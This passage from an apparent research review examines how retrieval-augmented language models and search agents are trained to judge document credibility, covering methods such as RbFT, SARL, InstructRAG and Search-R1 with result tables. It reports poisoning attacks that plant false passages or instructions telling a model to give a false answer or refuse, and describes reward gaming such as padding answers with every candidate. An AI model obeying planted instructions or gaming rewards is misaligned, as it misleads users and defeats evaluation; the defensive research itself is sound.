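Researchers can create the knowledge by falsifying documents themselves. Tu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RbFT*, did this with two models of about 3 billion parameters. They replaced some retrieved documents with off-topic, unhelpful or false ones, and trained the models on two tasks. In the first, the model grades every document in a list, and one of the four grades says that the document contains incorrect information. In the second, it has to give the right answer despite the bad documents. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share of exactly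 matching answers was:

| Training | Original documents | Each document false with probability 0.4 | All documents false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 32.8% | 9.0% |
| Grading documents | 49.7% | 41.3% | 22.7% |
| Answering despite bad documents | 42.7% | 39.9% | 30.3% |
| Both | 48.4% | 44.2% | 33.8% |

Learning to grade documents clearly improved the model's answers, even though it writes no grades when it answers. When every document was false, learning to grade helped less than practice in answering. The untrained model scored 26.5% with no documents, so the model trained on grading would have done better without the false ones. Qwen2.5-3B showed the same pattern, scoring 16.4% after training on grading, 21.6% after practice in answering and 25.1% after both.

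The benefit of the grading task is hard to isolate because the models in that row were also trained to answer ordinary questions with the original documents. Some of the gain, particularly the rise from 43.8% to 49.7%, may come from that training.

The labels are also an imperfect measure of credibility. Tu and colleagues labelled a document helpful if they had left it unaltered, whether or not it was true or useful, and incorrect if they had altered it. They altered the training and test documents in the same way, so a model could do well by detecting traces of the alteration or by rejecting whatever contradicts its memory. Neither method would detect an unfamiliar error written by a person.

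Another language model could supply the labels instead. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ReliableRAG* that training a model to reflect requires high-quality data that are hard to obtain, and that the skill transfers poorly to real settings that differ from the training data. Their system needs no training. It breaks documents into short facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and has a language model score the credibility of every fact in advance. It then selects facts by combining this score with relevance. The system outperformed earlier methods on three sets of multi-step questions with false statements added.

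Such scores could serve as labels for a token, but the token would inherit the evaluator's limits. The statement that Hearst entered publishing in 1890 is plausible, so an evaluator given only that statement must have learned the correct date to reject it. Cutting a page into bare facts also removes information such as who published it and when. A token trained on these labels would probably work best on facts the evaluator can already judge correctly, where retrieval is least needed.

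### Self-assessment learned from rewards

Correct answers are much easier to collect than credibility labels, and reinforcement learning can use them to train a model's assessments without labelled assessments. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*. Their method, SARL, uses written assessments instead of tokens and aims to make a search agent aware of what it has found and what it still lacks.

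During training, the agent searches and answers as usual. The same model then reads the whole trajectory in a fresh context, lists the facts that the question requires, checks whether the agent tried to establish each one, and ends with the word "complete" or "incomplete". If the verdict is "incomplete", the agent receives the assessment as feedback, resumes searching and answers again. After training, the agent works without this assessment.

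The reward for a trajectory with n assessments is:

R = (reward for the final answer) × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹ + 0.5 × (assessment reward)

The first part shrinks with every additional assessment, so the agent gains by searching thoroughly before it first answers. The assessment reward depends on how the correctness of the answer changes. It is 1 if the answer goes from wrong to right or stays right, −0.1 if it stays wrong, and −2 if it goes from right to wrong. For a trajectory with one revision and two assessments, and a final reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the totals are:

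| Answer before and after the revision | Final answer part | Assessment part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Right, then right | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Right, then wrong | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The first two totals are equal by design. If corrections received a higher reward, the agent could increase its total by giving a wrong answer first and then fixing it.

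This formula doesn't measure whether the assessment is accurate, so it might have worked only by giving the agent extra turns. Lee and colleagues tested this by replacing the assessments with random verdicts of "complete" or "incomplete". By the end of training, accuracy on held-out questions was 41.2% with random verdicts and 55.5% with real assessments, so the content of the assessments evidently matters. But the control also removed the list of required facts, so it can't show whether the list or the verdict improved accuracy.

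The researchers also checked whether Qwen2.5-7B could already recognize incomplete trajectories before SARL training, which would give the method an ability to build on. The model judged 73.2% of a set of failed trajectories incomplete. That figure is hard to interpret because the set contained no successful trajectories and the prompt told the model to choose "incomplete" in case of reasonable doubt.

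On ten sets of questions, SARL with Qwen2.5-7B averaged 42.9%, compared with 34.5% for ASearcher, the best competing agent, and 34.2% for Search-R1, which learns from an outcome reward alone. All three trained on the same 45,000 questions. The gains were largest on questions that require combining several facts. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, SARL scored 64.5% and Search-R1 44.0%, while on Natural Questions SARL was slightly behind ASearcher. Much of the improvement seems to come from searching more often. On HotpotQA, SARL averaged 7.9 searches per question and Search-R1 3.2. SARL also took 2.3 times as long to train.

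Lee and colleagues measured awareness directly by using GPT-5.2 to assess, in 100 trajectories, whether the agent recognised what it had found and what was missing. SARL met both criteria and answered correctly in 42% of cases, compared with 24% for Search-R1. Some of that difference reflects SARL's better accuracy, since the measure includes the final answer. Regardless of whether the answer was correct, SARL met both criteria in 49% of cases, and the other agents did so in at most 35%.

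AutoRefine and ReSeek, two agents that write a refinement or judgment after each search, reached only 17% on the combined measure. Both had become unstable in training with a limit of 32 turns, so their scores may understate what they can do under shorter limits. On a question about the father-in-law of Catherine I, a medieval Latin empress, AutoRefine searched once, wrote a wrong name in the space for its refinement, and gave that name as its answer. The example shows that a model can write text in the format of an assessment without assessing the evidence.

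SARL's assessment covers whether the agent has found enough information, not whether that information is true. The prompt tells the model to judge the search process and not the correctness of the final answer. The question about Flannery's employer requires finding who employed him and when that person entered publishing. An agent that finds Hearst's name and a planted page giving the year as 1890 has addressed both, so the assessment can properly return "complete".

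More searching might still turn up a page that contradicts the planted one, as it did for the agent that went on to read Hearst's own article and answered 1887. Lee and colleagues didn't test this, because their agents searched Wikipedia text without planted pages. They warn, though, that capable search agents may amplify misinformation when the retrieved evidence is biased, outdated or inaccurate.

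## Training on generated rationales

A reflection token can mark a passage as irrelevant but cannot explain why. A rationale is reasoning that a model writes about its documents before it answers, and it can explain, for example, that the dates on two pages conflict. Models can learn to write rationales by imitating examples. In InstructRAG, a language model that is given the correct answer writes these examples.

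### How InstructRAG works

Wei, Chen and Meng (2024), in *InstructRAG*, wanted a model to learn to separate useful passages from useless ones without paying people to label them. Their method needs only a retriever and questions with known answers:

1. The retriever finds five or ten passages for each training question.
2. A language model called the rationale generator reads the question, the passages and the correct answer. The prompt asks it to identify the useful documents and explain how their contents lead to the answer.
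3. The rationale, which includes the answer, replaces the bare answer in the training set.
4. A model called the rationale learner reads the question and the passages, but not the answer, and learns to write the rationale.

The last step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. By default, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, both generates the rationales and is fine-tuned on them, so it learns from explanations it could already write when told the answer. A variant without training instead puts two example questions and their rationales in the prompt.

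A program checked each rationale by searching it for the correct answer. It found the answer in 89% of all rationales, and in 98% of those for questions where at least one passage contained the answer. A rationale can pass this check even if its explanation is poor.

The prompt also instructs the generator to explain the answer from its own knowledge when no document is "aligned with the answer". Suppose the retriever returns only three planted pages, all giving 1890 as the year Hearst entered publishing. The generator has been given the answer 1887, so it disregards the pages and writes an explanation from its stored knowledge of Hearst. The learner is then trained on those pages with a target text that ends in 1887. If the learner already has the date stored, it learns to favor stored knowledge over documents that contradict it. If it doesn't, it learns to state a date for which it has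 no basis. It can learn either habit without examining the pages, and the prompt contains no instruction to abstain.

### Gains over ordinary fine-tuning

Wei and colleagues tested the method on five question sets, with passages from Wikipedia, and compared it with fine-tuning the same model to write only the answer. The scores are percentages for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the second column shows how often the retrieved passages contained the answer.

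| Questions | Answer in passages | No training | Two example rationales in the prompt | Ordinary fine-tuning | InstructRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 68.7 | 62.3 | 64.2 | 61.0 | 66.2 |
| TriviaQA | 73.5 | 71.4 | 76.8 | 73.9 | 78.5 |
| Natural Questions | 68.8 | 56.8 | 62.1 | 56.6 | 65.7 |
| ASQA | 82.2 | 40.0 | 44.7 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 40.7 | 43.4 | 50.4 | 56.1 | 57.2 |

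InstructRAG beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1.1 to 9.1 points. It also kept improving as the number of retrieved passages grew, while the other methods levelled off or got worse.

However, the scoring favours rationales. Except on ASQA, which has its own measure, a response only had to contain a reference answer, as in the tests of Self-RAG, so a rationale that discussed both 1887 and 1890 would pass. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that longer responses tend to score higher. When GPT-4o judged the Natural Questions responses instead, ordinary fine-tuning scored 65.1% and InstructRAG 69.7%, reducing the gain from 9.1 points to 4.6. The untrained model scored 67.6% when given two example rationales, so more than half of the 4.6-point gain required no training.

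### Removing the answer or the documents

The researchers also varied what the generator could see and trained a new learner on each set of rationales:

| Source of the training text | PopQA | ASQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only (ordinary fine-tuning) | 61.0 | 43.8 |
| Template listing the passages that contain the answer | 59.6 | 46.3 |
| Generator sees the answer but no documents | 64.5 | 45.2 |
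| Generator sees the documents but no answer | 65.2 | 46.4 |
| Generator sees both | 66.2 | 47.6 |
| Generator sees both and has 70 billion parameters | 67.0 | 49.1 |

A learner trained on rationales from a generator that saw no documents still gained 3.5 points on PopQA, compared with 5.2 for InstructRAG. Those rationales couldn't explain what was wrong with the documents, so most of the PopQA gain doesn't depend on imitating assessments of passages. It may come from recalling relevant facts before answering, or from the lenient scoring of long responses. On ASQA the learner gained only 1.4 points, compared with 3.8 for InstructRAG, so the documents mattered more there.

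Hiding the answer from the generator lowered scores by about one point on each set. This small drop is reassuring, because a generator that can't see the answer can't dismiss a passage merely for contradicting it. But the bad passages in these tests were mostly off topic, and a generator can recognise an off-topic passage without knowing the answer. Knowing the answer would matter much more for a false passage that addresses the question directly, and the researchers added no passages of this kind to the tests.

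### Chain-of-Note and RAFT

Two earlier methods also trained models on generated reasoning. In *Chain-of-Note*, the model writes a note on each passage before it answers. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write notes for 10,000 questions from Natural Questions and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on them. The notes cover three situations: a passage answers the question, a passage gives context from which the model can work out the answer, or the passages are irrelevant and the model should answer "unknown" if it doesn't know.

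*RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) presents a training method for specialised collections such as medical papers and software documentation. The method mixes one useful document with four distractors. GPT-4 is given the correct answer and writes reasoning that quotes the useful document between special markers. In one example, the question is in which city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The reasoning quotes a passage linking the family to the Oberoi Group and another placing the group's head office in Delhi. It doesn't mention a third passage, about a Ritz-Carlton hotel in Jakarta.

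The three methods ask for different statements about a bad document:

| Method | Does the writer see the correct answer? | What the rationale should say about a bad document |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Note | The published instruction doesn't include it | That it is irrelevant, or gives only context |
| RAFT | Yes | Nothing |
| InstructRAG | Yes | That it isn't useful, if the rationale mentions it at all |

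None of the methods in this section checks whether a relevant document is true. In *An Empirical Study of Retrieval Augmented Generation with Chain-of-Thought* (2024), which follows RAFT's method, GPT-3.5 writes the reasoning from only the question and the useful documents, so the reasoning can't discuss the distractors.

Both methods improved accuracy on the problems they were built for. When every passage was irrelevant, Chain-of-Note raised the average exact-match score on three sets of questions from 39.7% to 47.7%. When every passage was relevant, the score rose less, from 64.9% to 67.7%. On questions about recent news, the model declined to answer about 10 percentage points more often. Writing the notes increased the time per question from 0.6 seconds to 12. Yu and colleagues also trained a model half the time with notes and half without, then had it answer without notes. This model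 was as fast as the ordinary one and kept most of the benefit.

Adding the written reasoning to RAFT raised accuracy from 25.6% to 35.3% on HotpotQA and from 59.1% to 74.0% on questions about the Hugging Face software library. It lowered accuracy slightly on one of the five datasets. RAFT also leaves the useful document out of some training examples while keeping the same target answer, which forces the model to memorise answers. This suits a fixed collection, where the same documents will come up again, but it trains the model to rely more on memory than on the documents it is given.

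### Later work

Newer methods use harder distractors or require more explicit judgments. In *PrismRAG* (2025), Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues at Meta trained models on useful evidence mixed with subtly misleading passages and taught them to plan their reasoning. Average factuality rose by 5.4% across 12 benchmarks. *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) trains models with rewards instead of imitation, although its prompt still requires them to judge only which sentences are useful. Other researchers have fine-tuned models on deliberately noisy examples or on trajectories in which a model weighs the authority of sources.

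*From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest successor to Chain-of-Note. Its models label each document as supporting, partially supporting or irrelevant, then classify any conflict among the documents, using categories such as "outdated information" and "misinformation", before they answer or decline. The researchers fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on fewer than 900 examples, which a panel of language models had labelled.

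Training greatly improved abstention, as measured by an F1 score that combines the share of a model's refusals that were justified with the share of necessary refusals it made. Untrained models scored at most 0.43, while trained models scored at least 0.83. When the prompt was short, models trained on the same examples without the reasoning did worse on every measure, so the written judgments seem to have helped.

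The models didn't become consistently better at finding the true answer. The share of responses that adopted it rose in seven of 12 comparisons, about what chance would produce. With the shortest prompt, Qwen2.5-7B's share fell from 75.7% to 68.6%. The labels help explain this, because a false page that answers the question counts as supporting evidence. The label for source quality comes only from the page's web address, and just 20 of the 943 training and validation examples involve misinformation.

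*Parameters vs. Context* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) directly addresses false documents with a method called TRACE. The model debates each training question with a stronger critic while a third model judges. Fine-tuning then makes the correct answers from the debate more probable and the wrong ones less probable. Each example has a label showing which source to trust (the model's memory, the documents or both), based on which supports the known answer. The researchers report better resistance to misleading documents. But they discard questions that neither source answers correctly, so the training never includes false documents about subjects unfamiliar to the model.

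### Reasons that depend on the answer key

The argument for training on rationales has three premises: a good rationale contains the reason for rejecting a document, a model that imitates the rationale learns that reason, and the reason also applies to new documents.

The first premise can fail when the writer knows the answer. Suppose the retriever returns three passages about when Hearst entered publishing. Passage 1 is planted and gives 1890. Passage 2, from Hearst's biography, gives 1887. Passage 3 is about the poem "Casey at the Bat" and mentions that Hearst's newspaper, the San Francisco Examiner, printed it in June 1888. A generator that has been told 1887 could write either of these rationales:

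| Basis for rejecting passage 1 | Rationale |
|---|---|
| A checkable reason | Passage 1 gives 1890, but passage 3 shows that Hearst already had a newspaper in 1888. He can't have entered publishing two years later. Passage 2 gives 1887, which fits. The answer is 1887. |
| The known answer | Passage 1 gives 1890, but it is unreliable. Passage 2 is reliable and gives 1887. The answer is 1887. |

Both rationales reject the false page, and both would pass InstructRAG's check because they contain 1887. If the answer key wrongly gave 1890 for the same passages, the generator could still use the second rationale by swapping the passage numbers and the years. It couldn't adapt the first this way, because nothing in the passages rules out 1887. In the second rationale, "unreliable" therefore means only that the page's answer differs from the key.

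The second rationale still has some value for training. If the key is right, the word "unreliable" marks a page with a false answer, and the model being trained might learn visible signs that predict such pages. It might equally rely on its memory or on traces of the falsification, as with RbFT's labels. The rationale doesn't indicate which to use, so it teaches little more about credibility than the bare answer would.

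Models can produce the first kind of rationale. One of Yu and colleagues' questions asks when the United States last hosted the Summer Olympics. The ordinary model answered 2016, based on a passage about Chicago's bid for the 2016 Games. The Chain-of-Note model wrote that the passage didn't include the outcome of the bid, and correctly answered 1996 from another passage. Anyone can check that reason against the text. But the passage about the bid was true, so the reason concerns only whether the passage supported the answer.

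### What the learner picks up

Models trained to imitate step-by-step reasoning don't reliably learn the reasoning along with the answers. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) reports that models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on questions, documents and step-by-step reasoning, often gave right answers after wrong steps. It also reports a case in which training on wrong steps with right answers lowered accuracy, but *Position* (2025), summarising the same experiments, reports that such training outperformed training on correct steps. Separate tests are needed to establish whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer.

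Mathematics provides the most direct test of examples written with the answer in view. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, gave an open 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 problems, with and without a full worked solution in the prompt. The solution raised its score from 30% to 98% and shortened its average response from 13,054 tokens to 1,873. Words that express doubt or checking, such as "wait" and "maybe", fell from 182.5 per response to 8.8. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses of each kind:

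| Training responses | AIME 2024 (competition problems) | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 92.2% |
| Correct, written without the solution | 51.0% | 90.9% |
| Correct, written with the solution in view | 20.2% | 65.5% |

All the training responses were correct, but those written with access to the solution severely harmed the model. Kim and colleagues explain that it learned a confident style that assumes information it won't have when it works alone. A rationale has the same fault if it calls a page unreliable because its writer already knew the answer.

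The damage is probably smaller in InstructRAG, whose generator is given a name or a date instead of a worked solution. When Kim and colleagues cut the solution down to its final write-up, without the exploratory reasoning, the model's responses were almost as long and tentative as those it wrote without help. InstructRAG's learner also did slightly better when the generator was given the answer.

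Attempts to fix the fault have had mixed results. *Tailoring Teaching to Aptitude* (2026) tested pushing a model away from the style of a teacher given the answer. Performance briefly rose above the starting point, then collapsed, with the model producing long text without reasoning. *Learning from Self-Generated Responses* (2026) removes the answer key. The teacher receives the model's own attempts instead, and training gives more weight to those that a judge rates as reliable. Using the judge's ratings improved average accuracy in a model with 4 billion parameters. If the retrieved documents included planted ones, the judge would have to recognise attempts misled by them without having the answer.

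### New and planted documents

The skills learned through InstructRAG carry over to new tasks. Wei and colleagues trained a model on PopQA's simple questions and found that it beat ordinary fine-tuning on both ASQA and the multi-step questions of 2WikiMultiHopQA. The same model also improved at coding. With retrieved programming documents, it solved 64.6% of problems on the first try, compared with 59.8% for the original model. Without retrieval, the score still rose from 58.5% to 60.4%, so part of the benefit does not come from judging documents.

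Planted documents are a harder test. Zhang, Xin and colleagues included InstructRAG among the defences in their 2025 benchmark of poisoning attacks, with GPT-4o mini as the model. The rates below show how often the attacker got the intended response on Natural Questions:

| Planted text | No defence | InstructRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Passages that state a false answer | 62% | 57% |
| Instructions to give a false answer | 94% | 41% |
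| Instructions to refuse to answer | 85% | 7% |

Rationales helped a great deal against planted instructions but very little against plausible false statements. A reader who knows nothing about the subject can still notice that an instruction is out of place in a reference passage, but not that a date is wrong. As in the tests of Self-RAG, planted passages filled most of the retrieved context. The benchmark also seems to have used the version with examples in the prompt, so it doesn't show how well a model fine-tuned on rationales would do.

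*Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) argues that, besides attack rates, evaluators should measure how a defence changes answers when there is no attack, and whether a model endorses the planted answer or only mentions it. That distinction matters particularly for rationales, because a model has to mention 1890 to explain why the page that gives it is wrong.

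## Outcome rewards in search-augmented models

Training with an outcome reward requires only questions with known answers, not written rationales. Jin and colleagues trained Search-R1 this way, and it has become a standard baseline for later search agents.

### The Search-R1 training loop

Search-R1 runs the usual loop of a search agent and puts each part of an attempt in a marked block. The model writes "think", "search" and "answer" blocks, and the program returns passages in an "information" block. The model must open a new think block whenever it receives information. If it writes neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts an instruction to rethink, and the attempt continues.

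Jin and colleagues' prompt specifies only the format of the blocks and doesn't mention checking sources, because they wanted to see what behaviour the reward alone would produce. The reward is exact match on the answer block, so the model's reasoning affects the score only if it changes the answer.

Training maximises the following quantity, averaged over questions and attempts:

reward − β × KL(model in training ‖ original model)

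The KL divergence measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of the original model, and the constant β sets the strength of the penalty for that movement. The penalty discourages the model from producing strange text that happens to score well.

Most of the runs used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward and calculates the advantage by comparing the actual reward with that prediction, whereas GRPO compares several attempts at the same question. GRPO learned faster at first, but its reward collapsed in long runs.

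### Masking the retrieved text

A trajectory contains both the model's own words and passages retrieved from the index. If an attempt includes two searches that return six 100-word passages in total, and the model's reasoning, queries and answer come to 150 words, four fifths of the trajectory is text the model didn't write. A plain update would treat the retrieved passages as the model's own writing. If the attempt answered 1887 and earned a positive advantage, the update would also make the model more likely to write any planted sentence in those passages that gave 1890.

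Search-R1 therefore masks the retrieved tokens, as Self-RAG's training did. Only tokens the model wrote count toward the update and the KL penalty. In a test with Qwen2.5-7B, masking raised average accuracy from 34.3% to 43.1%, with gains on all seven question sets.

The model still reads the masked passages, and everything it writes afterwards depends on them. Training can therefore change how it responds to a planted page without teaching it to reproduce the page.

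### Results on seven question sets

Jin and colleagues trained the agent on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, then tested it on those two sets and five others. The table shows the percentage of exact matches for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Questions | Memory only, untrained | Three passages, untrained | Reward training without search | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 13.4 | 34.9 | 29.7 | 48.0 |
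| TriviaQA | 40.8 | 58.5 | 53.9 | 63.8 |
| PopQA | 14.0 | 39.2 | 20.2 | 45.7 |
| HotpotQA | 18.3 | 29.9 | 24.2 | 43.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 25.0 | 23.5 | 27.3 | 38.2 |
| MuSiQue | 3.1 | 5.8 | 8.3 | 19.6 |
| Bamboogle | 12.0 | 20.8 | 29.6 | 43.2 |
| Average | 18.1 | 30.4 | 27.6 | 43.1 |

Search-R1 beat ordinary retrieval by 12.7 points on average, and the gain extended to datasets it hadn't trained on. But part of any such gain doesn't come from the documents. Reward training raised the score from 18.1% to 27.6% even when the model couldn't search, probably because the model learned to reason towards an answer and to word it as the references do. The difference between the last two columns, 15.5 points, is a fairer measure of the search itself.

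The choice of algorithm also affects results considerably. The same base model averaged 35.0% when trained with GRPO, while an instruction-tuned version did slightly better with GRPO (39.6%) than with PPO (38.5%). Differences of a few points between reward designs should therefore be interpreted cautiously.

The agent also learned to search more often as training went on, without seeing examples of good searches. All of its passages came from the 2018 copy of Wikipedia, with no planted pages. The results show that an outcome reward can teach a model to find and combine facts in a mostly accurate index, but they don't show how the model would handle a false page.

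### Partial credit and its side effects

Many later agents replace exact match with the F1 score, which gives partial credit for shared words:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

| Answer | Reference | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1887 | 1887 | 1 | 1 |
| in 1887 | 1887 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 1887 1890 | 1887 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 1890 | 1887 | 0 | 0 |
| October 23, 2015 | October 23, 2016 | 0 | 0.67 |

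F1 penalizes harmless differences in wording less, but it weakens the reward for choosing between conflicting documents. A model that lists both 1887 and 1890 earns 0.67 whichever is right, so listing both earns more on average than choosing one, unless the model is more than two-thirds sure of its choice. A long answer copied from a false document can also earn most of the reward if only one word is wrong.

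Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZEROSEARCH*, adopted F1 for a different reason. In preliminary experiments with a reward they called exact match, the model wrote excessively long answers, which increased the chance of including the correct one. Strict exact match requires the whole answer to equal the reference and wouldn't reward such answers, so the check they used was probably looser. If a reward accepts any answer that contains the reference, a model can earn it by listing every candidate in its documents.

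In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Search-R1 with different rewards. The version trained with F1 increasingly failed to give any answer, though its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed fairly stable. A missing answer and a wrong one both earn 0, so the reward did little to discourage missing answers on questions the model usually got wrong. Deducting 0.1 from attempts with no search and 0.1 from attempts with no answer fixed the problem.

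Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, obtained the opposite ranking with Qwen3.5-0.8B. They trained it on MuSiQue with three rewards: exact match, F1, and F1 with a floor of 0.1 for a wrong answer in the correct format. They ran each version with three random seeds. The table gives the average percentage of exact matches on the same seven question sets. Its last row covers the deductions for the two larger models and the format floor for the smallest.

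| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3.5-0.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 42.2 | 29.7 | 27.1 |
| F1 | 39.1 | 28.8 | 30.5 |
| F1 with deductions or floor | 42.9 | 32.1 | 30.7 |

Jayadas and colleagues suggest that the exact-match reward left the small model with too little to learn from. They used GRPO with groups of five attempts, and fewer than 5% of early attempts matched exactly. If every attempt had a 4.8% chance of success, 78% of groups would contain no successes and would therefore produce no update. F1 can still rank five wrong answers by their overlap with the reference. The researchers didn't record how often every attempt in a group received the same score, but exact match produced the smallest updates in every set of runs.

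The choice of reward mainly affected how often the agents finished. On multi-step questions, the agents trained on exact match failed to complete 22.8% of their attempts, compared with 12.7% for F1 and 5.0% for F1 with the floor. Among attempts that finished after two searches, the agents trained on exact match were the most accurate, at 38.6%, compared with 37.8% for F1 and 34.1% for F1 with the floor. So partial credit doesn't seem to have improved how well the agents read their evidence.

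The ranking is uncertain. Exact match came last with all three seeds after up to 180 training steps, which would happen by chance one time in 27. In the one run that continued for about 310 steps, exact match recovered from 24.9% to 31.8% and narrowly passed F1 with the floor. The two studies differed in algorithm, training questions and model generation, so model size may not explain their disagreement. Jayadas and colleagues point out that F1 does worse than exact match only where the model stops answering, and nobody yet knows what triggers that.

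Much of what these rewards teach is format. In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, a follow-up to Search-R1, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) added credit for using the blocks correctly. This raised the 7B base model's average under GRPO from 35.0% to 42.0%, but lowered the instruction-tuned version's from 39.6% to 37.8%. Xu and colleagues did slightly better with a prompt that didn't ask for reasoning before each action (42.2%) than with the original Search-R1 prompt (40.3%). Before one run with the original prompt collapsed, the model had begun to accumulate think blocks. An agent can evidently earn this kind of reward without writing an assessment of its evidence, and a longer think block isn't necessarily a better one.

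### What large laboratories disclose

Developers of much larger models have also published some details of their search training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes an agent that visits more than 200 web addresses per task. The agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, almost entirely through reinforcement learning.

*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open model with about 750 billion parameters, describes building multi-step search questions from more than two million web pages. The developers removed questions that a model without tools answered correctly at least once in eight attempts, as well as those that an early agent could solve in a few steps. Another agent checked the rest and rejected questions with several valid answers, inconsistent evidence or a wrong reference answer. As in Search-R1, training updates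 exclude text that the model didn't write.

These filters keep the reward accurate and force the model to search, but they probably also remove useful practice in judging credibility. If training includes only questions the model can't answer from memory, the model can't use its memory to catch a false page. Discarding questions with inconsistent evidence also removes some of the conflicts it could learn from. The model may still find unreliable pages while it searches, but none of these steps labels pages by credibility.

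Other reports from 2026 focus on how searches are organised and how long they run. Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a system that splits a task among sub-agents working in parallel. Reinforcement learning updates only the model that coordinates them, so it doesn't change how the sub-agents read a page. *KARL* (2026) describes an agent that Databricks, a data and AI firm, trained to search company documents. On one set of hard questions, the median number of steps per attempt fell from 50 to 20 after the first round of training.

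### What the reward pays for

How much an agent gains from judging its documents depends on how often they are wrong. Suppose its memory is right on 40% of questions, independently of whether the document is right, and each question comes with one document. There are four possible cases:

| Document | Memory | Share of questions if 90% of documents are right | Share if 30% are right | What earns the reward |
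|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 36% | 12% | Either |
| Right | Wrong | 54% | 18% | Following the document |
| Wrong | Right | 4% | 28% | Using memory |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6% | 42% | Neither |

An agent that always follows the document earns the reward in the first two rows, and one that always uses memory earns it in the first and third. A perfect chooser, which picks the right source whenever there is one, earns it in all but the last. If d is the share of documents that are right, their average rewards are d, 0.40 and 0.40 + 0.60 × d:

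| Share of documents that are right | Follow the document | Use memory | Perfect chooser | Gain over the better fixed habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.06 |

When most documents are accurate, judging them perfectly raises the average reward by only 0.04 over believing them all. In that case, the model gains by following the document over memory on 54 questions and by doing the opposite on only 4. When only 30% of documents are right, ignoring them all earns a higher average reward than believing them all (0.40 against 0.30). Judgment helps most when documents are right about as often as memory, because neither always believing documents nor always ignoring them then works well.

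Imperfect judgment can even lower the reward. Suppose the agent correctly identifies 90% of true documents and 90% of false ones, and whenever it rejects a document it answers from memory, which is right 40% of the time. If 90% of documents are right, it earns 0.81 from the true documents it accepts, 0.036 from memory after wrongly rejecting true ones, and another 0.036 from memory after rejecting false ones. The total is 0.882, less than the 0.90 it would earn by following every document. To break even, it would have to judge at least 93% of each kind correctly. If only 30% of documents are right, it earns 0.534, compared with 0.30 for always following the documents and 0.40 for always using memory, and 61% accuracy is enough to match the better of the two. An agent trained with a mostly accurate index may therefore lose reward when it starts to question documents, until its judgment becomes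 very accurate.

In the follow-up by Jin and colleagues, an agent adopted a fixed habit to suit its index. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with a search step that returned random passages, and the agent quickly learned to stop searching. It averaged 24.1%, compared with 43.0% for an agent trained with a good retriever. With a weaker retriever that matches keywords, the agent searched more often, presumably because another query had a fair chance of finding something useful. The experiment shows that an outcome reward can teach a model to avoid a source that never helps, but it doesn't test credibility, because the random passages were off topic rather than false.

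A high score doesn't show which skill produced it either. An agent could match the perfect chooser's 0.94 by recognising false documents and using memory only for those. It could get the same score by recognising when its own memory is right, using it on those questions, and following the document on all the others without examining it. In practice both skills would be imperfect, and training with this reward favours whichever is easier to learn.

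It is a simplification to assume that memory and documents are correct independently of each other. For well-known subjects, the pages are probably better and the agent's memory more reliable, which would leave fewer questions where the page is wrong but the agent remembers the right answer. In that case, with an accurate index, the agent would gain even less reward from judgment than the table suggests.

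### When neither source has the answer

In the last row of the table of cases, the document is false and the model doesn't know the answer. Suppose it also can't retrieve a true passage. It then earns 0 whether it believes the document and answers falsely or recognises the document as false and declines to answer. Exact match therefore doesn't reward declining over believing the document, however obvious the falsehood. Guessing is slightly better than either, because the guess might be right.

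The usual remedies for weak rewards don't help here, and some make matters worse. Under Xu and colleagues' deductions, repeating the false answer earns 0 and leaving the answer out earns −0.1. Under the format floor that Jayadas and colleagues tested, a false answer in the right format earns 0.1. Both changes encourage an agent to answer whether or not it has grounds to. A reward that deducts points for wrong answers would favour abstention, though it has its own problems.

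Rejecting a false page can earn a reward if another search could find a true passage. If rejection leads the agent to a true page half the time, it earns 0.5 on average, while belief still earns 0. Training with an index that contains both planted and true pages, like the one in the Hearst example, could therefore reward suspicion even on unfamiliar questions. The agent would have to use another of its limited searches after finding what looks like a complete answer.

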